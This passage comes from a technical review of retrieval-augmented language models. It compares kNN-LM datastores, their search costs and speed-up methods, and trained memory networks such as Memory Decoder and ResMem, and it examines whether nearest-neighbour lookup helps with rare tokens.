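or 8,196 bytes per position. Their sample of Wikipedia had 74.6 million positions, and its datastore took up 570 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The sample was about one 64th of English Wikipedia, so the whole encyclopaedia would need around 39 terabytes.

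A BM25 keyword index and its passages together took 3.5 to 3.7 bytes per position, less than a two-thousandth as much, but the index can't compare hidden states.

Han and colleagues needed retrieval only to prepare training data for another network. They report that switching from nearest-neighbour to keyword search reduced the files they had to keep from 602 to 32 GiB. Almost all of this saving comes from not storing the full-precision keys. The compressed nearest-neighbour index took up 5.1 GiB and the finished training data 27.0 GiB, so deleting the keys afterwards would also have left about 32 GiB, though the keys would still have needed 570 GiB of temporary space.

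### Search time per token

The original reports on kNN-LM, SPALM and RETRO all give search times, from which one can work out a figure per token.

| System | Entries searched | Reported time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM, WikiText-103 | 103 million | 25 minutes for 250,000 tokens | 6 ms |
| SPALM, WikiText-103 | 110 million | 6–8 hours on 1,000 CPUs | 0.20–0.26 CPU-seconds |
| SPALM, news | 852 million | 18 hours on 9,000 CPUs | 0.68 CPU-seconds |
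| RETRO, largest datastore | 28 billion | 10 ms per 64-token chunk | 0.16 ms |

These figures are not directly comparable. The kNN-LM figure is elapsed time for the whole test, including the base model's own computation. SPALM's figures are total processor time. On the news text, the elapsed time was 0.08 milliseconds per token because 9,000 CPUs shared the work. RETRO's figure is the delay from one search divided among 64 tokens, and it depends on how many processors share that search.

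The two SPALM figures are easier to compare with each other. The news datastore had almost eight times as many entries, and each search took about three times as much processor time. The square root of eight is about 2.8, so the increase fits the square-root rule for partitions, though two measurements aren't enough to establish the rule.

When a model generates text, the delay from each search matters more than the total processor time. In a perplexity test, the whole text is available from the start, so the system can send many queries at once. During generation, the model must finish each search before it can choose the next token and form the next query. At one search per token and 6 milliseconds per search, a 500-token answer includes three seconds of searching. RETRO would search seven times at 10 milliseconds each, or 0.07 seconds in total.

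The measurement by He and colleagues is cleaner because they ran the base model and the kNN-LM on the same machine, with one GPU for the network and 32 CPU cores for the search. The WikiText-103 base model processed 3,847 tokens per second alone and 277 with retrieval. The model therefore took 0.26 milliseconds per token and the lookup took 3.35, about 13 times as long. Retrieving eight neighbours was no faster than retrieving 1,024.

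The system reached these speeds using approximate distances. When it read the full keys from disk to compute exact distances, it processed less than one token per second, because the 1,024 keys for each token were scattered across a 200-gigabyte file. At that speed, Khandelwal and colleagues' 25-minute test would have taken almost three days, so they presumably kept their keys in memory.

Even with short codes, a search reads a lot of data. Jiang, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *RAGO*, report that ScaNN scans about 18 gigabytes of codes per second on one core of an AMD server processor. With the original kNN-LM settings, a search scores about 800,000 codes per query, or 51 megabytes, which would take about 3 milliseconds at this rate. Scanning the same share of a 3-billion-entry datastore would take about 80 milliseconds. Adding cores speeds up the search until they use all the memory bandwidth.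 FAISS typically uses more precise codes than ScaNN, and Jiang and colleagues note that its speed depends more on computation than on memory.

### Shorter keys, fewer entries and skipped lookups

Junxian He and colleagues tried to speed up the kNN-LM in three ways: shortening the keys, removing entries from the datastore and skipping some lookups. They tested each on WikiText-103 and on legal texts. For the legal texts, they used a base model trained on news and a datastore of 19 million tokens from legal texts.

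| System | WikiText-103 perplexity | Tokens per second | Legal perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.66 | 3,847 | 106.56 | 27,800 |
| kNN-LM | 16.65 | 277 | 12.64 | 1,052 |
| Keys of 512 numbers | 16.40 | 991 | 11.59 | 3,420 |
| 60% of entries | 16.86 | 446 | 13.33 | 1,451 |
| Some lookups skipped | 16.67 | 530 | 12.74 | 1,290 |
| All three | 16.67 | 1,835 | 12.29 | 5,708 |

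Shortening the keys was the most effective change. Using principal component analysis, He and colleagues reduced the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 for WikiText-103, and from 1,536 to 512 for the legal texts. Searches became more than three times as fast. Perplexity also fell, possibly because the index still uses 64-byte codes, so each byte of a WikiText-103 code represents eight numbers instead of 16. The software also rotates the shortened vectors to spread their variation more evenly, which may make the codes more accurate.

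Perplexity rose sharply with fewer than 256 numbers per key vector, and with fewer than 128 the kNN-LM did worse than the base model alone.

To remove entries, He and colleagues used a method called greedy merging. It goes through the datastore, looks up each entry's nearest neighbours, and merges those with the same next token into that entry. The surviving entry keeps a count, sᵢ, of the entries it stands for, and the neighbours' probability becomes

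$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) \propto \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} s_i \exp(-d(k_i, q))$$

In the example of the train from Marseille, the two "Paris" entries have squared distances of 1 and 2, and the "Lyon" entry has 3. If merging keeps the closer "Paris" entry and removes the other, the kept entry's weight doubles and the neighbours' probability for "Paris" rises from 0.91 to 0.94. If merging keeps the further one instead, the probability falls to 0.84. Merging only entries that are very close to each other keeps such errors small.

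Greedy merging did better than three other methods of removing entries, but using it to remove 40% of the entries still raised perplexity by 0.21 on WikiText-103 and 0.69 on the legal texts. One of the other methods clustered the entries for each common next word and kept only the cluster centres. This shrank the datastore to a fifth of its size, but perplexity was then higher than with no datastore. Another method kept the entries that came up most often as neighbours of the training text, and it did worse than the third, which removed entries at random.

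Skipping lookups makes sense because many of them do harm. The neighbours gave the true next token at least as high a probability as the base model did for only 39% of WikiText-103 tokens. A perfect rule would skip the other 61% and also lower perplexity. He and colleagues trained a small network to predict a separate λ for each token by maximising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p(w_t \mid c_t; \lambda_t) - a\,\lambda_t\big]$$

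where T is the number of tokens, p is the blended probability of the true token w_t in context c_t, and a = 0.05 sets a penalty for relying on the neighbours. The network's inputs include the hidden state, how confident the base model is, and how many different words followed the last few words in the training text. All of these are available before the search. The system then skips the lookups with the lowest predicted λ.

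On WikiText-103, the system could skip half of the lookups with almost no change in perplexity. On the legal texts, skipping a tenth raised perplexity by 0.1, because the neighbours did at least as well as the base model on 76% of tokens. The small network must also be trained on text that is in neither the training set nor the datastore, so He and colleagues used 90% of the validation text.

With all three changes, the WikiText-103 system was 6.6 times as fast, and perplexity rose by only 0.02. Subtracting the base model's time shows that the lookup became about 12 times as fast. The lookup then took about as long as the base model's computation, so removing the remaining lookup time would at most double the system's speed.

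The legal results are less impressive when compared with ordinary training. When He and colleagues trained the news model further on the legal texts, it reached a perplexity of 8.61 and ran at the base model's full speed. A datastore is still useful for a developer who can't retrain the model or who often has to change the stored texts.

### Pointers between stored contexts

When the system skips a lookup, it has only the base model's prediction. Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced RetoMaton in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*. RetoMaton can keep using neighbours without a new search by following a pointer from each entry to the one that comes next in the stored text.

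Suppose two neighbours of "She took the morning train from Marseille to" continued with "Paris" and one with "Lyon", and the next token is "Paris". RetoMaton drops the "Lyon" neighbour and follows the pointers from the other two to entries whose contexts end in "Paris". These entries are likely to be good neighbours for the next prediction. RetoMaton computes their distances to the new hidden state and blends their next tokens into the prediction as usual.

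Pointers alone soon stop leading to matches, because two texts rarely match for long, so RetoMaton also groups similar entries into clusters of about 100. A pointer then leads to a whole cluster, and the system can follow the pointer of any entry in it whose next token matches. When the number of clusters it can reach falls below a threshold, it runs a full search and adds the results to the neighbours it already has.

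On WikiText-103, RetoMaton skipped 81% of searches without raising perplexity above the ordinary kNN-LM's 16.65. When it searched at every token, perplexity fell to 16.08, because neighbours that have just predicted a token correctly are more likely to be right again. On the legal texts, perplexity fell from 12.34 to 10.49. Alon and colleagues also tested a model trained further on the legal texts, and RetoMaton lowered its perplexity from 8.61 to 7.10, or to 7.15 with half of the searches skipped.

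Some of this success depends on repetition. In the legal validation text, 62% of five-word sequences also appear in the datastore, compared with 21% for WikiText-103. In one WikiText-103 example, RetoMaton followed a passage of more than 200 tokens from an article about one silent film to predict an almost identical passage about another.

RetoMaton cuts search time by less than it cuts the number of searches, because it has to follow pointers and compute distances, with the full keys in memory. This extra work took negligible time compared with the slow search on a CPU index. With a faster index on a graphics processor, RetoMaton had to avoid about a third of the searches before it saved any time, and avoiding 81% would save roughly half of the time.

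### Guessing the neighbours and checking them later

RetoMaton changes the model's predictions, whereas the method in *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Serving with Speculation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the output, and therefore perplexity, unchanged. It works because successive searches often return the same entries or ones that follow them in the text, and because a datastore can answer several queries faster together than one after another.

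The system keeps a small cache of entries that it has already retrieved for the current request. It searches only this cache for the next s steps and generates text from the results. Then it sends all s queries to the full datastore in one batch. At the first wrong guess, it goes back to that point, uses the correct neighbours and continues from there. If each guess is right with probability γ, a batch advances the text on average by

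$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{s-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^s}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. With γ = 0.8 and s = 3, this is 2.44 steps per full search instead of one. A larger s means fewer searches but more wasted text after a wrong guess, so the system adjusts s as it runs.

The method made a kNN-LM up to 7.59 times as fast with exact search and up to 2.45 times as fast with approximate search. The second figure is more relevant to large datastores because they need approximate search.

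### Neighbours computed before training

SPALM's developers, like RETRO's, ran all the searches for the training text before training, which does not worsen perplexity because the keys stay fixed. With the neighbours saved, SPALM trained almost as fast as Transformer-XL, but Yogatama and colleagues still call the neighbour search the method's biggest limitation. It took 162,000 CPU-hours for the news text. The saved neighbours also do not help when the trained model generates new text.

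Wei and colleagues needed neighbours for all 207 billion tokens of the Pile to train a network to replace the datastore. At two bytes per number, the full keys would take 1.7 petabytes. They first reduced each key from 4,096 numbers to 256, then compressed it further with product quantization. They divided the partitions among many smaller indexes, sent each query only to the indexes that held its best partitions, and merged the results. Graphics processors searched these indexes in parallel.

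The results also take up a lot of space. Storing a probability for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary would take about 100,000 bytes per position, or 21 petabytes in all. Wei and colleagues saved only the tokens found among the neighbours, leaving out those with negligible probabilities. This left about 65 tokens, or 400 bytes, per position and roughly 83 terabytes in total.

### Measurements on recent systems

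Most recent speed tests measure retrieval of passages, not a lookup for every token. Jiang and colleagues found that searching up to 64 billion vectors can take over 80% of the time in a retrieval-augmented system, while searching the thousand or so vectors from a single long document takes less than 1%. Repeated searches add further delay because text generation pauses until the results arrive.

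*KatoANN* (2026) introduces a search method for recent CPUs and estimates how many GPUs running AI agents one search server can supply with passages. The agents search as they work, and the search must return at least 99.5% of the ten true nearest neighbours.

| Search system | Biomedical questions | Housing-law questions |
|---|---|---|
| KatoANN | 243 | 1,500 |
| SVS-LeanVec | 126 | 900 |
| CABANA | 25 | 170 |
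| ScaNN | Fewer than 11 | 200 |

ScaNN did poorly on the larger biomedical collection partly because the recall target was very high, and the last few neighbours take the most work to find. A kNN-LM can probably use a lower target, because each of its 1,024 neighbours usually has little weight. It would also search far more often than these agents do, so the number of processors per server doesn't apply to it.

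Looking up every token can add little response time if the datastore is small. *Routing by Analogy* (2026) does this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The lookup finds similar tokens in a set of 1,000 reference examples and helps choose the subnetworks. With compressed keys, the lookups increased response time by about 3.7%.

Two of the measurements above give a rough estimate of how much a large datastore would slow generation. Han and colleagues' base model, Mistral-7B, wrote 829 tokens per second on one A100 graphics processor while handling 16 requests at once, or one token per request every 19 milliseconds. At He and colleagues' original 3.35 milliseconds per lookup, 16 lookups would take 54 milliseconds, and the system would run at about a quarter of its normal speed. Their faster lookups would add under 5 milliseconds, or about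 24%, to the time per token. Both estimates assume a datastore of about 100 million entries, and Mistral's longer keys could make the search slower.

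## Training a network to imitate the lookup

A developer can also do all of the neighbour search in advance. They look up the neighbours of every position in the training text once, save the resulting probabilities, and train a second network to produce those probabilities from the context alone. The finished system runs this network instead of searching, so the developer can delete the datastore. Xu and colleagues tried a learned substitute in 2023, and much larger ones have followed since 2025.

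### Memory Decoder's loss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, use a small transformer as the second network and call it a memory. They build an ordinary kNN-LM datastore, retrieve neighbours for each context in the same text, discard the context's own entry and save the resulting probabilities. For a context c with true next token w, the memory's loss is

$$L = \beta \sum_y p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid c)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y \mid c)} \;-\; (1-\beta)\,\log p_{\text{mem}}(w \mid c)$$

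The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and large when the memory gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability among the neighbours. The other term is the ordinary next-token loss. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally.

The first term uses the neighbours because the training text shows only one next token for each context, while the neighbours show what else followed similar contexts. The second term keeps the memory's predictions close to the training text, because the neighbours sometimes don't include the true next token.

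The two terms train the memory towards a blend of the neighbours' probabilities and the true token. Suppose the train from Marseille went to Nice, and the three neighbours give "Paris" 0.91 and "Lyon" 0.09. With β = 0.5, the memory's target is 0.455 for "Paris", 0.045 for "Lyon" and 0.5 for "Nice". The second term restores the token that the discarded entry would have contributed, but gives it a fixed share.

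*MLP Memory* describes a related method that uses the same two terms. Perplexity was lowest with a weight of 0.4 on the KL term, and either term alone gave a higher perplexity. The memory is a stack of feed-forward layers that takes one of the base model's hidden states as input instead of the text. It worked best with a hidden state from about 70% of the way through the base model, well before the layer that gives the best kNN-LM keys.

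During inference, the base model and the memory process the same context in parallel. The system blends their predictions as a kNN-LM does, but the memory replaces the neighbours and its weight is written α instead of λ. The time the memory adds depends on its design. In Cao and colleagues' test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 1.28 times as long with a half-billion-parameter memory and 2.17 times as long with a kNN lookup. When Han and colleagues attached a memory of roughly half a billion parameters to Mistral-7B, the time increased by 64%, because the memory runs 28 transformer layers of its own for every token. A feed-forward memory with three times as many parameters added only 9%.

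### How much the neighbours contribute

Attaching a network trained on the right text should help even if it doesn't imitate neighbours. To test this on WikiText-103, Cao and colleagues also attached a network of the same size (124 million parameters) trained only to predict the next token. The table gives perplexities for two of their four GPT-2 models.

| System | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
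| Base model | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| With a kNN lookup | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| With an ordinary 124-million-parameter network | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| With a 124-million-parameter memory | 13.36 | 10.93 |
| Base model further trained on WikiText-103 | 14.76 | 10.16 |

The ordinary network achieved 72% of the memory's reduction in loss for GPT-2 small and 57% for GPT-2 XL. Imitating neighbours accounts for the remaining 28% and 43%. Part of this gain may come from less overfitting. The training budget allowed a network this small more than 50 passes over the text, and a target that spreads probability over several tokens is harder to memorise.

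The imitation beats the lookup, which is odd, but the comparison is uneven. The lookup's λ stayed at 0.25, while Cao and colleagues tuned the memory's weight to values between 0.55 and 0.80. The memory was also trained on the true next tokens, and it can give some probability to every token in the vocabulary.

The model that supplies the neighbours can be small. With GPT-2 small as the base model, perplexity was 14.01 when the memory learned from neighbours supplied by GPT-2 small and 13.77 when they came from GPT-2 large.

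### Neighbours for 207 billion positions

A standard search library can handle WikiText-103 but not the deduplicated Pile, which Wei and colleagues used for their larger memories. Each position in the training text needs a search over all the others, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. The Pile's 207 billion tokens form about 4 × 10²² pairs, four million times as many as in WikiText-103.

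Comparing every pair of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096-number keys exactly would take about 28,000 times as many multiplications as training that model. Approximate search skips most of the pairs but still requires 207 billion searches. He and colleagues measured 3.35 milliseconds per lookup with a datastore one two-thousandth the size. At that speed, one machine would need 22 years. A single index would also be too large for one graphics processor. It would take up 13 terabytes with the original kNN-LM's 64-byte codes, and each of Wei and colleagues' processors had 80 gigabytes.

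The pipeline therefore shortens the keys to 256 numbers, splits the index across graphics processors and saves only about 65 probabilities per position. The queries come from the training text, so they are all known in advance and can be searched in large batches. The system uses an HNSW graph of the partition centres to find the best partitions for each query, and it groups the queries by index so that each processor can search its own index for a whole batch at once.

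During training, the program reads only the saved probabilities for the current batch and rescales them to sum to one. The memory still predicts over the whole vocabulary.

### Pythia with a memory

Wei and colleagues trained memories with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and attached them to Pythia models, which were all trained on the Pile. Their 17 benchmarks include tests of general reasoning, answering factual questions and detecting false statements.

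| System | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.4 billion | 29.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 36.30 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 37.24 |
| Pythia-410M with 6.9-billion memory | 7.3 billion | 37.34 |
| Pythia-6.9B with 6.9-billion memory | 13.8 billion | 37.79 |

The fourth system's memory is itself a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, and Pythia-6.9B alone scores 36.30. Replacing the small model with Pythia-6.9B would therefore give 86% of the rise from 29.86 to 37.34, which leaves 1.04 points to explain. Wei and colleagues correctly emphasise that the system matches Pythia-12B with 39% fewer parameters, but that comparison makes the memory look more powerful than it is.

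Extra training could explain some of them. The memory starts from the finished Pythia-6.9B, which had trained on 300 billion tokens, and then trains on 300 billion more. Over both rounds, it uses about 15% more training compute than Pythia-12B, not counting the compute used to find the neighbours. The obvious control would be to train Pythia-6.9B normally on another 300 billion tokens and attach it to Pythia-410M in the same way. Wei and colleagues report no such test for the general memories.

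They also tuned α separately for each benchmark that had validation data, but made no such adjustment for Pythia-12B. In the tests that paired a base model with a memory of equal size, seven of the 45 reported α values are 1.00. At that setting, the score comes from the memory alone.

A fairer comparison is between Pythia-1.4B with a 1.4-billion-parameter memory, which scored 34.36, and Pythia-2.8B, which scored 33.89. The base model and the memory start from the same checkpoint, so together they match the larger model in total size and roughly in training compute, excluding the neighbour search. That search adds substantial compute because the keys came from the much larger Pythia-6.9B. The pair's half-point lead still suggests that the neighbours contribute something, though it is far less impressive than the headline result.

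### Memories for biology, law and finance

Wei and colleagues ran the missing control on specialised text, attaching two 1.7-billion-parameter networks to Qwen3 models. They trained one as a memory and the other in the ordinary way, using the same text and the same amount of compute for both.

| Attached network | Biology, 1.7B base | Biology, 8B base | Law, 1.7B base | Law, 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
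| None | 5.39 | 4.82 | 26.86 | 32.67 |
| Ordinary training | 13.00 | 11.31 | 29.10 | 37.98 |
| Memory | 23.21 | 20.02 | 30.78 | 41.91 |

The ordinary network achieved 43% of the memory's improvement in biology and 57% in law, with either base model. This is the best evidence that the neighbours' probabilities are useful in themselves. One remaining difference is that the neighbours came from a 4-billion-parameter model, so the memory may have learned from that model's better representations.

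Across biology, law and finance, the memories raised the average score by more than nine points for every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 27.00 to 36.09, compared with 31.81 when the model received five retrieved passages in its prompt. Nearly all of this lead over retrieval comes from biology. The memory led by only 1.2 points in law and was slightly behind in finance. The biology memory's training data also included material from the same collection of instructions and answers as the test, and so contained many examples of the expected answer format.

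The biology memory reproduces its targets closely. In a test on 1,024 contexts from its training text, and none from new text, its most likely token matched the neighbours' 87% of the time. The match rate was 99.5% where all the neighbours had the same next token, but 68% where their next tokens differed. The neighbours have the most to add to ordinary training in this second group.

### Learning from retrieved passages

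Han and colleagues object that these memories train without any information about the base model's prediction. A memory that imitates the neighbours well can still make the output worse, for example by overriding the base model's correct answer. Their alternative, ResMem, learns a correction to the base model.

ResMem also replaces the nearest-neighbour lookup. For each stretch of Wikipedia, a keyword search finds related passages, and Mistral-7B reads them before the stretch itself. The researchers save its 64 most likely next tokens at each position. Then the same model processes the stretch without the passages, and the memory learns to make up the difference. If z_B stands for the base model's scores before the softmax and s for the memory's, the final prediction is

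$$p = \text{softmax}(z_B + \gamma s)$$

During training, γ is 1, and the loss applies the same two terms as before to this combined prediction. Where the base model already matches the target, the memory's parameters barely change because there is nothing to correct. At inference, γ sets the strength of the correction, and the model needs no search or retrieved passage.

The table gives averages over five sets containing 38,627 factual questions in total. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and word overlap gives partial credit. The last two columns count the answers that each memory changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, using the same setting for all five sets.

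| System | Exact match | Word overlap | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.91 | 32.83 | – | – |
| Five passages in the prompt | 22.96 | 29.55 | – | – |
| Memory Decoder | 26.09 | 33.20 | 124 | 138 |
| MLP Memory | 26.38 | 33.72 | 633 | 482 |
| ResMem | 26.74 | 34.48 | 704 | 381 |

ResMem did best, but all the gains are small: its 323 additional correct answers are 0.84% of the questions. The retrieved passages made this model worse, whereas Shao and colleagues found large gains from retrieval on two of the same question sets. The table therefore doesn't show that a memory can replace good retrieval.

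The results for the older methods give reason to be cautious about their original reports. *MLP Memory* reports that its method raised Mistral-7B's score on Natural Questions from 20.63 to 25.20. In Han and colleagues' test with the same base model, the score rose from 18.31 to 18.59. They trained the memory for one pass over Wikipedia instead of the five listed in the original settings, which may account for part of the gap.

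Han and colleagues attribute much of the harm to overconfident targets. In their Wikipedia datastore, a single token held at least 95% of the neighbours' probability at 87% of positions. Mistral-7B gave one token that much probability at only 24% of positions with retrieved passages, and at 22% without them. This also weakens the case for using neighbours to supply several plausible continuations, since in this datastore they usually gave only one.

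A correction can be safer than a blend when the target is this sharp. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "Paris", the right answer, and 0.05 to "Lyon", while the target assigns 0.01 to "Paris" and 0.98 to "Lyon". Blending in a memory that matches the target, with a weight of 0.3, makes "Lyon" more likely than "Paris", by 0.329 to 0.318. A perfectly trained ResMem with γ = 0.3 keeps "Paris" ahead because it multiplies powers of the probabilities instead of averaging them.

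The correction's benefit is less certain in practice. When Han and colleagues trained both kinds of memory on the same passage-based targets, ResMem led in word overlap by 0.12 points, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.26. ResMem preserved more of the base model's correct answers (96.1% against 94.1%) but repaired fewer of its errors (1.5% against 2.3%). The training runs were short, but they suggest that ResMem's additional repairs in the main test came from the passage-based targets, not from the way it combines predictions.

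MLP Memory, which was trained to imitate nearest-neighbour lookup, had a perplexity of 7.44 on held-out Wikipedia articles. ResMem had 8.66 and the base model 9.96. Both methods predicted text better than the base model, but this did not mean they gave better answers.

### What is lost without the datastore

The survey by Zhoubian and colleagues classes a datastore as explicit memory partly because a system can address each entry directly. A trained memory is also a separate component, but the system cannot address individual documents in it, so an operator can attach or remove only the whole network.

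Text is harder to delete from a trained memory than from a datastore. Min and colleagues could remove the Harry Potter novels from SILO's datastore by deleting their entries. In a trained memory, the novels would have influenced the parameters both through their own text and through the neighbour probabilities of every other context that had retrieved one of their entries. To remove them completely, the developer would have to recompute those probabilities and retrain the memory from a checkpoint that had never seen the novels. For Wei and colleagues' largest memory, training alone used 300 billion tokens and 256 graphics processors.

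The same problem arises when adding or replacing a document. A datastore needs one pass of the base model over the new text and an update to the index, whereas a trained memory needs new neighbour searches and more training, which may also change what it retains from other documents.

Whole collections are easier to swap. An operator can switch from a biology memory to a law memory without changing the base model, or share one memory among several models. Because Memory Decoder takes text as input instead of hidden states, it works with any model that uses the same tokens. Cao and colleagues attached one half-billion-parameter memory per subject to Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Average perplexity on medical, financial and legal text fell from 14.30 to 4.06 for the smallest model and from 5.85 to 3.46 for the largest. To use the memories with Llama models, which have different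 tokens, the researchers replaced the memories' input and output layers and repeated a tenth of the training. A kNN-LM datastore is less portable because its keys come from one model's hidden states.

Tracing a prediction to its source is also harder, because a trained memory returns only the final probabilities, without the list of entries and weights that a kNN-LM's operator can inspect. Wei and colleagues describe their biology memory as more traceable than an ordinary network because it more often completes a hidden four-word phrase from its training text exactly, 56.5% of the time against 22.6%. That test measures copying, but it does not show which training examples the memory learned a phrase from, and many of the phrases occur in dozens of them. An operator who kept the datastore could search it afterwards for similar contexts, but could not tell which of the results had changed the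 prediction.

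## What the neighbours improve, where they fail, and why

Khandelwal and colleagues explained why a datastore helps a model that has already trained on the same text, and their explanation became the usual case for giving language models an explicit memory:

1. The model's hidden states already place contexts with similar continuations close together.
2. The rest of the network doesn't turn this similarity into good probabilities for rare patterns, because it would have to store each pattern in its parameters.
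3. A lookup should therefore help most with rare facts and names.

Several experiments gave reasons to doubt that kNN-LM's improvement comes from rare tokens, but Zhoubian and colleagues still credited it with better predictions of rare tokens in their 2026 survey.

### Evidence for the original argument

Khandelwal and colleagues examined by hand the predictions where the neighbours did much better than the base model. Most involved facts, names or near-copies of stored sentences. In one article, a singer makes her operatic debut in Italy in a work by Bizet. The base model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, while the neighbours gave it 0.624. The best matches were about Mahler's choice of operas and a London theatre, and shared only the fact that Bizet wrote *Carmen* with the article.

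Such examples show the largest improvements, but not how retrieval affects predictions of rare tokens on average, because a rare name that the search failed to find would not be on the list.

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Blending one with the transformer lowered validation perplexity by only 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. If the datastore lookup only matched rare phrases, the n-gram model should have worked about as well, so the hidden states must match contexts that are worded differently.

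The other experiment tested whether the model's parameters could replace the datastore by memorising the training text. Khandelwal and colleagues trained the same transformer without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. Its training loss fell to zero, meaning it predicted every training token perfectly. But its perplexity on validation text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary model, and blending the two lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by only 0.1.

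Xu and colleagues found the same in a more extreme case. After 92 extra passes over the training text, their overfitted model had a perplexity of about 1,700 on its own. Adding it to the base model lowered perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73. Memorising the next tokens is evidently not enough. The datastore keeps the exact tokens but finds them with hidden states from a model that has not overfitted.

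### How much of the gain needs a datastore

Xu and colleagues got about 55% of the lookup's improvement without any stored text, by blending in a separate output layer trained on the attention vector. This layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary instead of roughly 5,000.

The rest is harder to reproduce. Giving each token between two and nine trained vectors brought no further improvement, and neither did giving more vectors to frequent words. By contrast, perplexity fell almost steadily as Xu and colleagues increased the share of the datastore in use, and it was still falling between 90% and 100%. They suspect that the extra trained vectors for a word ended up close to one another, whereas the stored vectors come from contexts that differ.

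Their second cause is surprising: approximate search worked better than exact search.

| Neighbours | Distances | Best λ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0.172 | 19.74 |
| Approximate | Exact | 0.176 | 19.67 |
| Approximate | Approximate | 0.271 | 19.17 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that slight imprecision keeps the lookup from overfitting its training text. But most of the difference in the table comes from their third cause, the temperature, which was 1 in all three rows. When they tuned it, exact distances beat approximate ones with the full datastore, and approximate neighbours kept only a small advantage. Khandelwal and colleagues had also found exact distances better. Temperature and approximation therefore matter more for setting up a lookup than for explaining why one helps.

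Xu and colleagues found that three blended models plus a datastore clearly beat four blended models, so the lookup adds something that another copy of the model does not. The gain from adding a datastore to a single model doesn't show this by itself, because blending any two decent models usually lowers perplexity. When the team blended their base model with a copy trained from a different random start, perplexity fell to 18.94, slightly lower than with the datastore.

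The second premise also leaves open where the rest of the network fails. Xu and colleagues had suspected the softmax bottleneck. An output layer that computes tens of thousands of scores from about a thousand numbers can't produce every possible set of probabilities. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as the cause. For each test context, they searched for a final hidden state that would make the existing output layer reproduce the kNN-LM's probabilities. The base model had a perplexity of 20.13 and the kNN-LM 16.92, while the vectors they found gave 16.76. The output layer can therefore produce the better prediction, but the layers before it don't supply the right vector.

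Chiang and colleagues offer a partial reason. Training text often states a fact alongside irrelevant detail, and a model may learn to rely on that detail. They invented 500 villagers and trained GPT-2 XL on sentences that named a villager, added an unrelated description and then named a child. On test sentences without the description, the model's perplexity was 19.66, far worse than that of a model that knew the families, and a lookup reduced it only to 17.69. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, also failed a conversational version of the test.

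A small network trained to predict the next token from the datastore's keys reached 10.76, much better than the datastore itself. For the villagers, at least, the useful information was in the hidden states, and the network extracted it better than a searchable store did. On WikiText, the same kind of network achieved a little under half of the lookup's improvement.

If retrieval makes up for what a network fails to extract, it should help better networks less. Xu and colleagues' results fit this. Retrieval lowered perplexity by 19% for an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but by only 8% for one with 774 million.

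### Rare tokens

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida and colleagues tested the argument's conclusion by sorting tokens by frequency. They used GPT-2 XL and a datastore built from about 117 million tokens of WikiText-103. Since the usual test articles contain few rare tokens, they chose new articles with many unusual word sequences. The lookup lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the usual articles, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new ones. The reduction in loss on the new articles was about a third as large.

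When the true token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours gave it a lower probability on average than the base model did, and a much lower one when it occurred fewer than 1,000 times. The neighbours matched or beat the base model only for more common tokens. Changing the temperature or the number of neighbours didn't reverse the result for rare tokens.

The search often fails to find rare tokens. For tokens with fewer than ten entries, more than half of the searches returned no entry with the right token among 1,024 neighbours. For the most common tokens, nearly every search found at least one. The table gives four examples, with average probabilities over the test text.

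| True token | Entries in datastore | Neighbours | Base model | Searches that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

The base model probably predicts a word like "FreeBSD" well because an article about that operating system keeps repeating the name, and self-attention can copy it from earlier in the text. The datastore has only six entries for "FreeBSD", and they have to outrank millions of others to be retrieved.

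Nishida and colleagues also found that, for most entries with a rare next token, the nearest other entry has a different next token. Part of this is unavoidable, since a token that occurs only once has no other entry to match. Compression also distorts the keys of rare tokens more, but this explains little, since the correlation across tokens between compression error and the neighbours' advantage was only −0.20. Still, the hidden states seem to group contexts well when the next token is common and much less well when it is rare, although the original argument depends most on good grouping for rare tokens.

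Nishida and colleagues' measurements do not establish their conclusion that kNN-LM fails to improve the prediction of rare tokens, because they compare average probabilities rather than losses. Suppose the base model gives two rare tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, and the neighbours give them 0.10 and 0.40. The neighbours' average is lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.305. But if the neighbours get a weight of λ = 0.25, the blended probabilities are 0.475 and 0.1075, and the average loss falls by about 1.07. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge the difference but expect the two measures to follow similar trends. They may not, because the method's gains come from a few large improvements.

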